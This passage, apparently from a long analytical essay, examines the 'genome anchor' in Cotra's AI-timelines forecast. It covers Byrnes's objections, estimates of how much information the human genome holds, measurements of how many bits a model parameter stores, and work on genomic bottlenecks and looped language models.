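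The estimate moves up towards evolution if the search is less efficient than the formula assumes, and down towards a single lifetime if researchers can do without the search. In this structural sense, the genome anchor lies between the two. So does the long-horizon network, which has the same two loops but far more parameters to set.

### Byrnes's objection

Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* for comment in 2020, warning that the numbers were "very much in flux". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was among those who replied. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he recalled that his comments had questioned whether the genome anchor was useful at all.

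He began by saying that the genome anchor would make sense if people learned nothing during their lives, because all the complexity of adult thought would then come from the genome, and a search over genome-sized models could find it. But people do learn, and the brain can store far more than the genome can. Byrnes later put the genome at under one gigabyte and the synapses of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at over 100 trillion. After a reader corrected him, he added that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information, since 100 trillion in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He still thought it safe to say that almost all of a person's knowledge comes from experience.

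This does not refute the genome anchor, because the simulated lives exist to provide that experience. Byrnes raised this possibility in an aside, asking whether readers should picture a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step and carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. The parameters would correspond to the genome and the hidden state to the synapses. The problem he saw was that such networks usually have more parameters than hidden-state values.

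The mismatch is large. In the simplest recurrent network, every unit feeds every other, so a network of *n* units has about *n*² parameters. A network with 7.5e8 parameters therefore has about 27,000 units, and its hidden state has one number per unit. To match the synapses of a brain, it would need at least 1e14 numbers. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, come closer because they keep a record of every token they have read. A transformer with the shape of GPT-2 and room for a million tokens would hold about 1.5e11 numbers in memory, which is a hundred times its parameter count but still several hundred times too few to match the brain.

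Byrnes mainly objected that Cotra had matched the parts of biology to the wrong parts of machine learning. The brain goes through one long run, during which it gets nearly all the information in an adult's mind, much as a neural network gets nearly all its information during training. He concluded that a lifetime corresponds to a whole training run, and that the genome corresponds to what researchers decide before the run starts.

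| In biology | On the genome anchor | According to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| The genome | The model's trained parameters | The architecture, the learning rule and their settings |
| One lifetime | One episode within a training run | One complete training run |
| An adult's synapses | What the model has stored by the end of an episode | The model's trained parameters |
| Evolution | One complete training run | Researchers' design work, with some repeated runs |
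| Number of lives needed | About two billion | 10 to 100 |

He guessed 10 to 100 runs, a figure "not based on anything in particular", after considering how developers train their largest models. They can't afford to try thousands of settings at full size, so they study small models and extrapolate. He believed OpenAI had trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once. In his 2021 post on the lifetime anchor, he lowered the guess to as few as one or two full-length runs, plus many smaller studies.

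At 1e24 FLOP per lifetime, 10 to 100 runs take between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude below the genome anchor. If each run uses as much computation as the adjusted lifetime anchor, the total is between 1e29 and 1e30 FLOP, still more than three orders of magnitude below. GPT-4's training used about 2e25 FLOP, which is already within the lower range. Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to need an algorithm that nobody has found yet, so this is not evidence against his view.

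In 2020, one reader asked how Byrnes's version would change the forecast. Another worked out that it needed only one or two orders of magnitude more computation than the lifetime anchor. With Cotra's other assumptions unchanged, her charts then gave a probability of about 50% that transformative AI would arrive by 2035. Her own forecast centred on the 2050s, a date that the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) rejects as no longer plausible. The earlier date has held up better, but this does little to settle which correspondence is right, because changes to several other inputs would also have brought the forecast forward.

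Someone else pointed out that adding the lifetime anchor to the genome anchor barely changes the total, because even the adjusted lifetime figure of 1e28 is negligible beside the genome anchor's 3e33. This is a good answer to the complaint that the genome anchor leaves out learning during life, but it doesn't settle whether the outer search is necessary. A reader who liked Byrnes's comparison thought it would be useful to learn when researchers can find good settings by shortcuts and when they would have to "boil the oceans".

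### Could a search design the learner?

Byrnes developed his case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence. He compared the genome to the program code for an agent that plays Pac-Man, a lifetime of learning to the agent's training, and an adult to the trained agent. In this comparison, the engineers who write the code take the place of evolution.

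Byrnes argued that engineers had always worked this way. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of random designs. Researchers had likewise written every familiar learning algorithm by hand. He thought automated search worked best for programs that take little computation to run, so that the search can test millions of them, and that are too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, but a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and he thought it needed only a few simple principles.

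The time each test takes is a serious problem for the genome anchor. Byrnes expected a learner that starts with no knowledge to need at least weeks or months of real time to understand the world, and perhaps more than a year. He found it implausible that developers would wait while an automated search changed the learner in small steps. They would instead study each result, guess at improvements and test them on a small scale. A few dozen runs would give the search only dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust some settings but not to invent a learning algorithm.

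How much this matters depends on how fast a brain-sized model can run. In the post on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes estimated that a setup like AlphaStar's could run one at about 80 times real time, and that later hardware might be faster. At that speed, a life of five and a half years takes 25 days, so the outer loop completes 15 rounds a year. To reach 1,800 rounds in a year, the model would have to run more than a hundred times faster.

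The other half of his rule concerns complexity, which affects how many lives the search would need. In the comments on the 2021 post, a critic cited work by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which an evolutionary search found temporal-difference learning, a standard method for predicting future rewards. Byrnes replied that people had written thousands of lines of code around the part the search supplied. That part contained at most 104 bits, or 13 bytes, and the researchers had made sure that temporal-difference learning was among the options. The search in the genome anchor would have to set 750 million parameters.

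Byrnes guessed that the layout of the neocortex, meaning which regions connect to which and how each one is tuned, takes hundreds or low thousands of bits to specify. If each life supplied one bit, a search for a thousand bits would need at least a thousand lives, or about 2e27 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of the genome anchor. However, his guess leaves out the learning rule that every region uses, which he expected people to work out for themselves.

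Byrnes's critics had a strong counterexample in GPT-3. It can read a thousand-word article and answer questions about it, using a procedure that gradient descent, not a programmer, found while training the model to predict text. Byrnes accepted that this was learning of a kind, but doubted that it could go on building new knowledge without further training, if only because the model could take in a limited amount of text at once. One commenter took a more moderate view, concluding from the slow progress of meta-learning up to 2021 that a search of this kind could still work but might take more like 1e33 operations than 1e28. The 1e33 figure is close to the genome anchor, but it adds little support for the anchor because the commenter gave no derivation.

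They also disagreed about how efficiently the resulting learner would run. A network might, for example, sort a list through a long series of matrix multiplications, which is much slower than a normal sorting program. Byrnes thought this could slow the learner by orders of magnitude, while the commenter expected a slowdown of much less than a factor of ten. If Byrnes is right, the model would need well over 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, and the genome anchor would rise in proportion.

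Cotra and Byrnes disagree partly because they were answering different questions. Cotra estimated the computation needed with the algorithms of 2020 and a few more years of effort. In the post on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes assumed that the brain uses a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and that people could understand it but had not yet worked it out. He said he didn't exactly believe these assumptions. He also noted that Cotra had more or less explicitly rejected them, and wondered whether he should even say he disagreed with her.

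If Byrnes's assumptions hold, the lifetime figure might be too high. Cotra counted the computation needed to imitate the brain synapse by synapse, and a programmer who understood the algorithm could skip much of that. Byrnes's example is a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a rhythm, which a computer can replace with one line of code for a sine wave. He gave a chance of more than 25% that training would cost under $10 million once researchers understood the algorithm. The date of transformative AI would then depend mainly on when somebody discovers the algorithm, rather than on computation. The genome anchor estimates the computation needed by developers who never discover it and have to search instead.

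### What pretraining corresponds to

By 2026 the question had become more concrete, because developers had models that learned a great deal during training and then learned again from the text they were given. Byrnes compares a lifetime to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. On the genome anchor, the long-horizon training that produces a good learner corresponds to evolution.

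In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a technical adviser to Cotra's project, placed pretraining somewhere between lifetime learning and evolution. He said that models train on trillions of tokens, while no person sees trillions of words. But a model starts from random numbers, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs, so part of pretraining makes up for what evolution gave the baby. He thought the same was true of the reinforcement learning that follows. He placed a model's learning from a long text, which doesn't change its parameters, between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

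Patel asked why companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use particular office programs if models could learn so well on the fly. Amodei answered that the aim was broad practice that would carry over to other tasks, as it had when developers moved from narrow collections of text to the whole internet. He also said it was puzzling that models needed so much more data than people, but that this probably didn't matter.

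How much a model has to make up for depends on how much evolution built into the brain. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes Byrnes's view that the brain has a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained neural network, and a steering subsystem that guides it. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, or measures of error, to train different parts of the cortex. If the inherited part is mostly cost functions like these, researchers might write their own replacements, which favours Byrnes's short search. Pretraining has more to replace if the inherited part also includes a lot of detailed structure that learning depends on.

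Amodei's comparison does not give a number, and where pretraining falls between a lifetime and evolution depends on whether one measures computation or experience. GPT-4's training used about 21 human lifetimes of computation, which is very close to the lifetime end. Measured by experience, pretraining is further toward evolution. At the reading speed Cotra used for GPT-3, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens amount to about 470 lifetimes. Existing models can take in so much experience with so little computation because they use far fewer FLOP per subjective second than a brain does. The genome anchor requires more than a hundred million lifetimes of experience, at ten times the brain's FLOP per subjective second. Calling pretraining a midpoint, as Amodei in effect does, therefore gives no support to the genome anchor's total.

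Evolution and pretraining also differ in how much learning they keep. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals of one generation carry out billions of steps of learning, and that what they learned is lost when they die. Natural selection keeps only a slight shift in which traits are common. In pretraining, what the model learns from one text stays in its parameters when it reads the next. A genome-sized model would be closer to evolution in this respect, because it is too small to store what it learned in one life and would have to learn it again in the next. This repetition accounts for most of the computation. Byrnes considered avoiding it by copying the learner's knowledge from each version to the next, but thought people would then have to design the format of that knowledge, and therefore much of the learner itself.

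Throwing the knowledge away may have a benefit. As Byrnes observed, any task meant to reward learning is easier for a model that already knows the answers, so training may produce knowledge and neglect the ability to learn. Evolution avoided this because a genome is too small to hold much knowledge about the world. But the small size may not be essential. Long-context models have plenty of room for facts, yet Amodei told Patel that they are very good at learning from a context of a million tokens. At Cotra's rate, that is about four days of non-stop reading, far less than the years of experience in one of the genome anchor's lives.

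## How much information a genome holds, and whether a byte equals a parameter

The genome anchor's parameter count is based on two rough assumptions, that the genome holds about 750 megabytes of relevant information and that one trained parameter is equivalent to one byte. Most human DNA has no known use, which makes the count too high, but this error is partly offset because a parameter stores less than a byte.

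### Where the 750 megabytes come from

DNA is a chain of chemical units of four kinds, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. It has two strands, and A on one strand always pairs with T on the other, and C with G. Each pair therefore carries only as much information as a single letter. Choosing among four letters takes two bits, and a byte is eight bits, so four base pairs fill one byte. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs:

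3e9 × 2 / 8 = 7.5e8 bytes

More exact counts hardly change this. The blog post *How Much Information is in DNA?* (Dynomight, 2025) puts chromosomes 1 to 22 at 2.875 billion base pairs, the X chromosome at 156 million and the Y at 62 million. One copy of each comes to 773 megabytes. People inherit a copy from each parent, so nearly every cell carries about 1.5 gigabytes, the figure given in the textbook chapter *A genome owner's starter pack* (Pritchard, 2023). Cotra's choice to count a single copy is reasonable because the second mostly repeats the first. Dynomight's best estimate is that any two people's DNA is about 99.6% identical.

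The human genome can store about 750 megabytes, a figure undisputed to within a few percent. This capacity depends only on length, so a random string of 3 billion DNA letters would have just as much. Mice have about as many base pairs as humans, and onions have about five times as many, enough to store about 4 gigabytes.

### How far the sequence compresses

Another measure of the information in a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No general method can calculate this length, but every compression program gives an upper limit. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) compressed a complete human genome to about 539 megabytes, or about 1.4 bits per base pair instead of two, which was the best result on a public benchmark at the time. A language model trained on DNA came fourth on the same benchmark with 1.47 bits, according to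 *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models*. Researchers have written more than forty specialised compressors since 1993, so a much smaller file looks unlikely, although nobody can rule it out.

Some programs shrink a human genome by more than 99%, to under 15 megabytes, by storing only its differences from a reference genome. The size of the resulting file is the wrong quantity for the genome anchor, because the file leaves out everything people have in common, including nearly all the instructions for building a human brain.

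Compression also can't separate useful DNA from useless DNA. A stretch that has mutated at random for a hundred million years is almost incompressible, even if an animal could lose it without effect.

### How much of it natural selection maintains

Biologists compare species to find the useful part of the genome. Animals with a harmful mutation tend to leave fewer descendants, so useful DNA changes more slowly than the rest. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, compared 240 species and found that at least 332 million bases of the human genome, or 10.7%, had changed unusually little. At two bits each, these bases hold 83 megabytes.

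Other estimates differ by a factor of a few. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, put the constrained share at about 253 million bases, or 63 megabytes. Their co-author Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, notes that the newer method gives between 239 and 367 million bases when it starts from other mammals. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, a companion to the 240-species study, puts about 13% of the genome under some degree of selection, but its analyses use only the 3.5% with the clearest signs of selection, which is 101 million bases or 25 megabytes.

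The ENCODE project, a large effort to catalogue the working parts of the genome, reported a much higher figure in 2012, finding that about 80% of the genome had some biochemical function. It counted activity such as a protein attaching to the DNA, whether or not the animal benefited. Ponting gives a reason to doubt that such activity means much. Of 15.6 million places where gene-regulating proteins attach, 88% show no sign of conservation between species. Selection is the better test for the genome anchor in any case, because the hypothesis concerns what evolution had to search for. If any of the four letters works equally well at a position, evolution didn't have to find a particular one.

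The 83-megabyte estimate could still be too low or too high. Comparisons between distant species miss DNA that became useful only recently, and Ponting cites an estimate that about half the DNA that selection maintains in placental mammals is useful only in particular lineages. But two bits per conserved base is too many, because many bases can change without harm. For example, several three-letter sequences specify the same building block of a protein. In the 1960s the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that natural selection had added about 0.2 bits a year to the genome since the Cambrian period began, about 540 million years ago. That comes to only about 13 megabytes, excluding what earlier life had already accumulated.

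Dynomight would prefer to ask how short the DNA could be and still produce a person with the same appearance and abilities. He guesses that 2% to 25% of it would be enough. He converts this to 60 to 750 megabytes, but he counts the two bits per letter twice. The same guesses give 30 to 375 megabytes for both copies of the genome together. He adds that the real answer is unknown and will probably stay unknown for a long time.

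### The brain's share, and earlier arguments from genome size

No one has established how much of the genome concerns the brain, and there may be no clear answer, because many of the genes that build and run neurons do the same work in other cells. The brain's share would hold about 8 megabytes if it were a tenth of the conserved DNA, and about 42 megabytes if it were half.

Ray Kurzweil made a guess of this kind in a 2010 talk. He said that removing repetition would compress the genome's 800 million bytes to about 50 million, and that about half of those described the brain. He concluded that the brain's design was about as complex as a million lines of computer code, which engineers could manage. The best lossless compression of the genome is still more than ten times as large as his 50 million bytes. But his figure is fairly close to the amount of DNA that natural selection maintains,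 so it is more plausible than his claim that removing repetition would produce it.

The computer scientist Eric Baum had used the size of the genome for a different purpose in *What Is Thought?* (2004). He compared DNA to a program's source code and the brain to the running program. He thought that a short program that accounts for a huge amount of experience is likely to handle new situations well, and that evolution had found such a program. Byrnes's complaint about the genome anchor applies here too, since an adult's mind also contains a lifetime of learning. Baum's answer was that people can learn so quickly only because evolution gave them the right starting assumptions.

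The biologist PZ Myers criticized Kurzweil's version, arguing that the genome specifies proteins and doesn't contain a design for the brain. He said the brain emerges from cells interacting with each other and their surroundings, which a count of bytes can't describe. Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome only to set an upper limit on the information in the design, and had never proposed working out the brain from the DNA sequence. His reply is reasonable, but it assumes that whatever reads the genome adds no information to the design.

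### Inheritance outside DNA

A genome does nothing without a cell to read it. Pritchard compares it to software, which needs hardware to run. A biologist with the complete DNA of a small dinosaur probably couldn't grow one in an ostrich egg, because the egg would supply the wrong proteins and signals at the start. On this view, an animal inherits more than the 750 megabytes in its genome. The length of a program similarly depends on what its language already provides. Solving a set of linear equations takes one line in a language with a built-in solver, and perhaps a page in a language without one.

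The main reply is that every tissue, and to a large extent every species, uses the same machinery to interpret DNA. The code that translates DNA into proteins is nearly identical in all living things, so it can't contain the plan of a human brain. For example, one innate connection between particular groups of neurons in different parts of the brain makes a starving animal spend less energy on producing heat. Nothing in the chemistry of proteins favours this connection over a useless one that would give the animal goose bumps. If the egg or the womb determined which connection formed, selection could have favoured the useful one only if eggs or wombs had varied in this respect and passed the difference on. Such inherited differences lie overwhelmingly in DNA. The genome also encodes the proteins that make up most of the machinery, so the 750 megabytes already include the instructions for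 them.

The womb probably adds little to the brain's design. Some babies born 10 to 15 weeks early develop normal brains, so the last weeks of pregnancy can't be essential. A weaker argument is that people vary even though they all develop in the same type of womb. This shows that the differences between people come from DNA, but not where their shared traits come from.

So the objection does little to weaken the genome as a measure of inherited brain design, but it weakens the use of that number in AI more. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and changing the language can add up to the length of a translator between the two. Biologists comparing two animals can ignore this because both use nearly the same language. An AI developer has no cell to interpret the genome, and would have to write a program that turns 7.5e8 numbers into a brain-sized learner. The training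 estimate omits the effort of writing that program.

The environment also supplies information that the genome can leave out. People seem to be born ready to learn a fear of snakes, and can learn it quickly by watching a frightened adult. The genome then needs to supply only a rough snake detector and a readiness to learn, and adults supply the rest. A genome-sized model could leave out the same details only if its simulated world reliably supplied them.

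### Why development creates no useful design for free

A short description can produce something large. Many video games, for example, build an entire landscape from a single number, called a seed. But this doesn't show that a genome could produce a brain with far more design in it than the genome had.

Suppose a player wants a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular place, and describing it takes 100 bits. The game's program contains no information about what the player wants, so a random seed has about one chance in 2^100 of producing the arrangement. The player should expect to try about 2^100 seeds, or 1.3e30, before finding it. If seeds are 64 bits long, there are only 1.8e19 of them, and the chance that any of them works is about one in 69 billion. The program generates an enormous and intricate landscape, but hardly any of it is what the player wants.

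Programmers could rewrite the game so that the arrangement appeared often, but they would then be putting the 100 bits into the program instead of the seed, and they would still need a source for those bits. The same holds for embryos. Protein folding is very hard to simulate, but a random gene still tends to make a useless protein. Every specific, useful feature of the brain that doesn't come from learning must therefore use up some of the inherited information.

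Regular structures take up very little of the genome. Each human kidney has about a million filtering units, but the genome needs only one description of a unit and an instruction to repeat it. If much of the brain consists of repeated circuits, it can be far larger than its description. Computation can also replace description when the goal is simple to state. For example, a short program could search every possible design for the one that scores best on some test, and that design might look very complicated. The search requires computation, which the training estimate is meant to measure.

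Learning adds information from outside. The code that trains a large language model is tiny compared with the finished model, and most of what the model contains comes from its training text. The genome can also be short because the brain learns, but that doesn't show how many parameters a network needs to hold such a short description.

### How much a parameter stores

A byte equals a parameter only if each parameter stores eight bits, and every measurement so far is lower. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on invented biographies whose facts, such as birthdays and employers, were chosen at random, so the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding each parameter to eight bits after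 training did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding to four bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on strings of random tokens. Such strings contain no pattern to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from memory. The researchers gave each network more and more strings until the amount it memorized stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits rather than 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

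*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. Newer experiments show how much the figure depends on the setup. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 bits per parameter in small networks memorising random labels for short inputs. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) obtained 3.95 bits when they trained every parameter of a small language model. They also tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model and train separately. Most adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, and those of nearly equal size differed by half depending on which part of the network they modified.

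Storing the genome's 6e9 bits would take about 1.7e9 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, slightly more than GPT-2 has. It would take 3e9 at 2 bits and 7.6e9 at 0.785 bits. Cotra's conversion of one parameter per byte therefore gives two to ten times too few parameters to store a whole genome.

But these experiments measure how much a network can memorise, whereas a genome-sized model would have to use its parameters to specify a learner. A network's capacity does not determine what it learns in training. Song and Ye trained networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some networks had more than enough capacity to memorise all the answers, yet learned the general rule without memorising them first.

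How much a model stores also depends on the kind of feedback it gets. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in some training records and trained the same adapter in two ways. It stored 92% of the information in the secrets when they showed it the correct answers, but none when it learned only from rewards for its own answers, because it rarely tried the right digits and so rarely earned a reward. Models in the genome anchor's outer loop would learn largely from rewards, spread over years, so the rate at which useful information reaches the parameters may well limit such a run long before their capacity does.

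### What the corrections do to the estimate

If data grow in step with parameters, the training estimate changes in proportion to the parameter count. The table starts from Cotra's stated median of 3e33 FLOP. The first six rows keep her conversion of one parameter per byte, and the others use measured storage.

| What the parameters have to hold | Parameters | Estimate multiplied by | Training FLOP |
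|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the genome | 7.5e8 | 1 | 3e33 |
| Both copies | 1.5e9 | 2 | 6e33 |
| One copy, compressed | 5.4e8 | 0.7 | 2e33 |
| Conserved DNA, 332 million bases | 8.3e7 | 0.11 | 3e32 |
| Most clearly conserved DNA, 101 million bases | 2.5e7 | 0.03 | 1e32 |
| A tenth of the conserved DNA, for the brain | 8.3e6 | 0.011 | 3e31 |
| One copy at 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.7e9 | 2.2 | 7e33 |
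| One copy at 2 bits per parameter | 3e9 | 4 | 1e34 |
| One copy at 0.785 bits per parameter | 7.6e9 | 10 | 3e34 |
| Conserved DNA at 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.8e8 | 0.25 | 7e32 |
| A tenth of the conserved DNA at 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.8e7 | 0.025 | 7e31 |

Counting only conserved DNA, at 3.6 bits per parameter, is probably the most defensible choice, because it leaves out DNA whose exact sequence made little difference to fitness and uses a measured conversion rate. This lowers the estimate by a factor of four, which is smaller than the spread in estimates of how much data each parameter needs. Counting only the brain's share of that DNA could lower the estimate by about another factor of ten, but that number is a guess.

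Every row lies well inside the three orders of magnitude that Cotra allowed on either side. She took that range from her comparison of models with brains, and thought the byte count itself was fairly certain. She considered information in the genome a much less "conceptually fraught" idea than the computing speed of a brain. But counting only the DNA that shapes the brain, instead of all of it, can lower the estimate by two of those three orders of magnitude.

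Cotra's range starts at 750,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits each, these could hold 2.7 million bits, equivalent to only 0.4% of the conserved DNA. On Byrnes's guess, the layout of the neocortex would fit in fewer than a thousand parameters, so Cotra's range effectively excludes a search for the layout alone.

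## First reading: a compact design that unfolds into a large model

On Cotra's first reading of the genome anchor, researchers starting in 2020 could design, in two to five years, an architecture that has only about 7.5e8 parameters, runs on as much computation as a brain, and becomes transformative once trained. She was "quite skeptical" of this. Researchers have since built models that reuse a few million parameters many times, and models with broad abilities that reuse their parameters only slightly, but no published model combines extreme reuse with broad ability.

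### Who does which part of the work

Researchers would write the developmental mapping, a program that turns a list of 7.5e8 numbers into a network as large as a brain. Training would choose the numbers, each of which has to account for between 130,000 and 1.3 million of a brain's synapses. The network would then learn most of its connections from experience during each run.

The trained numbers might specify, for example, how many types of unit the network has, which types connect to which, and how much a connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active. One such number can govern millions of connections. In this design, training would have to find the learning rule, whereas Byrnes expects researchers to write it.

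Learning has to fill a large gap between the information in the genome and the information in the brain. Even at one bit per synapse, a common estimate for the brain before birth is 1e14 bits, about 17,000 times what the genome holds. *Lost in translation* calls this an "information chasm" and concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone.

A model would have to take in about 580,000 bits per second to set 1e14 synapses independently, at one bit each, during a life of five and a half years. Reading four words a second supplies about 200 bits per second, even if the text is uncompressed. Such a run would therefore need something like the rich simulated world in Cotra's sketch, unless many of the connections follow repeated patterns and so hold much less than one bit each.

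### Thirteen million operations per parameter

The compact design would perform 1.3e7 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. That is 13,000 times the top of the ordinary range (0.1 to 1,000) and 400,000 times the value Cotra used for the neural network anchors (about 30).

Using a parameter once normally takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the compact model would use each parameter nearly seven million times in the time a person takes to read three or four words. An ordinary language model uses each parameter about once per token.

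A subjective second is an amount of data, so doing more computation on the same data raises the FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Reasoning models use their parameters somewhat more in this way, because they write a long chain of thought before answering. A model that writes 30,000 tokens about a question that takes a person ten minutes performs about 100 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which is still within the ordinary range.

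Conventional programs can easily exceed the required ratio. Cotra mentions the chess computer Deep Blue, which had a limited set of tuned numbers for things like king safety and examined roughly 200 million positions a second. Even if only a tenth of those numbers mattered in any one position, each accounted for more computation per second than a parameter would in the genome anchor. But people wrote the search that used those numbers, whereas the first reading requires a high ratio in a model that learned most of its abilities.

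### Knowing how to unpack a genome

Cotra's first objection was that researchers would need far more specific knowledge than they had. The designers of an ordinary network don't have to understand how the brain works, because they supply a huge number of adjustable parameters and training sets their values. She said that cutting the parameter count by a factor of more than a million (her own central figures give 400,000) would be a substantial step towards ordinary programming, where people must know how the program should work.

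Biologists can't yet explain how development turns a genome into specific, useful circuits. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási and colleagues (2023) call this a mystery and add that artificial evolution has not reproduced the process well enough to discover powerful architectures systematically.

Researchers have still found ways to generate large networks from short descriptions. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) traces some of them to pattern-producing networks, which Kenneth Stanley and others developed in 2009. In these, a small network takes the positions of two neurons and outputs the strength of their connection. In 2016, David Ha and colleagues introduced hypernetworks, small networks that output the weights of larger ones and can be trained with ordinary gradient methods.

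Other methods grow a network by rewriting symbols. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) describes one that repeatedly replaces each symbol with four symbols from the level below, until they form a complete table of connections. Each round doubles the width of the table, so the length of the description grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. A network with 1e11 neurons, about as many as a human brain has, would take 37 rounds. But such short descriptions can produce only very repetitive tables, and perhaps none of these describes a network that learns well.

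The neuroscientist Anthony Zador did the work closest to the genome anchor. He argued in 2019 that the plan of every brain has to pass through a "genomic bottleneck" between generations. He and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). In their method, according to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), every neuron in a large network has a label, and a small genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and learns to reproduce the weight that ordinary training found for the connection between them.

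For example, two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million connections between them. Ten bits are enough to tell 1,000 neurons apart, so the genomic network needs 20 inputs, ten for each end of a connection. With 50 units in its middle layer, it has about 1,100 parameters, or one for every 900 weights it generates.

Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude. The networks generated from these compressed versions could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. On harder problems, they also adapted better to new tasks, which matters because the genome anchor requires a good learner.

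*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genomic network specifies a distribution for each weight, and the weight is drawn from it at random. This version works better than specifying fixed values when compression is high, particularly for larger networks. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) measured how repetitive generated networks are. Two to six basic patterns were enough to reconstruct the generated weights of a network's first 30 modules, while directly trained weights needed more than 25 patterns. The test problems were simple, such as telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones (parity).

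If a generator produces 1,000 weights per parameter, each pass through the large network uses about 2,000 FLOP per generator parameter. At 3.5 passes per subjective second, the total is 7,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which is well above the ordinary range but still about 1,900 times too low for the genome anchor.

These experiments don't demonstrate the reduction in data that the genome anchor depends on. If the small network copies weights that ordinary training has already found, someone first has to train the large network on all the data it needs. Training would need less data only if it searched the short descriptions directly.

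At the size of a brain, one-byte labels for 1e11 neurons would take more than 100 times the capacity of the genome, so a compact design would have to generate the labels by rule too, perhaps from each neuron's type and position. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* describes a similar approach by Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022), who used an evolutionary search to set the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a nearby neuron of another. The resulting networks could perform basic computations and control movement without learning, which shows that connection rules for cell types can encode innate skills. A transformative model would need rules that produce a general ability to learn.

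### Would a compact design already be saving money?

Cotra also argued that if networks with so few parameters for their computation could achieve impressive results in language, games or image recognition, while still needing few data points per parameter, researchers would probably have adopted them already, because they would save a lot of training computation. Researchers had not adopted them, which suggested to her that such a design would require either understanding how the genome builds a brain or inventing something equally effective.

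Looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times where an ordinary model would use new layers, provide a test. Four loops through the whole network quadruple the computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models, called Ouro, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. With four loops, the models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion, respectively, on most benchmarks.

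Fewer parameters did not mean cheaper training, however, because every loop costs as much as a new set of layers. To measure what a loop is worth, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops. All had a total depth of 20 layers, so a model with more loops had fewer distinct layers. They fitted this formula:

effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_loop

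N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N_loop the number in the looped layers, and r the number of loops. Running a layer again would be as good as adding a new one if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0. The measured value was 0.46, so with four loops the looped parameters are worth about 1.9 times their number but take four times as much computation to run. One model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

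The same formula can be used to estimate roughly what extreme reuse might achieve. Suppose a model with 7.5e8 parameters used all of them 400,000 times as often as an ordinary network does. It would do as much computation as an ordinary network with 3e14 parameters, but would perform only about as well as one with 3e11, a thousandth as many. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the eight loops that Schwethelm and colleagues tested, and it may well be too high. In *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026), the last four loops of an eight-loop model brought almost no improvement.

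Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, did find a saving with two loops. They compared models with equal training time instead of equal numbers of operations. Their looped model stored fewer layers, which freed memory and let the hardware work more efficiently. They used the gain to make the layers wider. The looped model, with 20 billion parameters, overtook an ordinary model with 30 billion after about 600 billion tokens. Returns diminished quickly with further loops, so they stopped at two.

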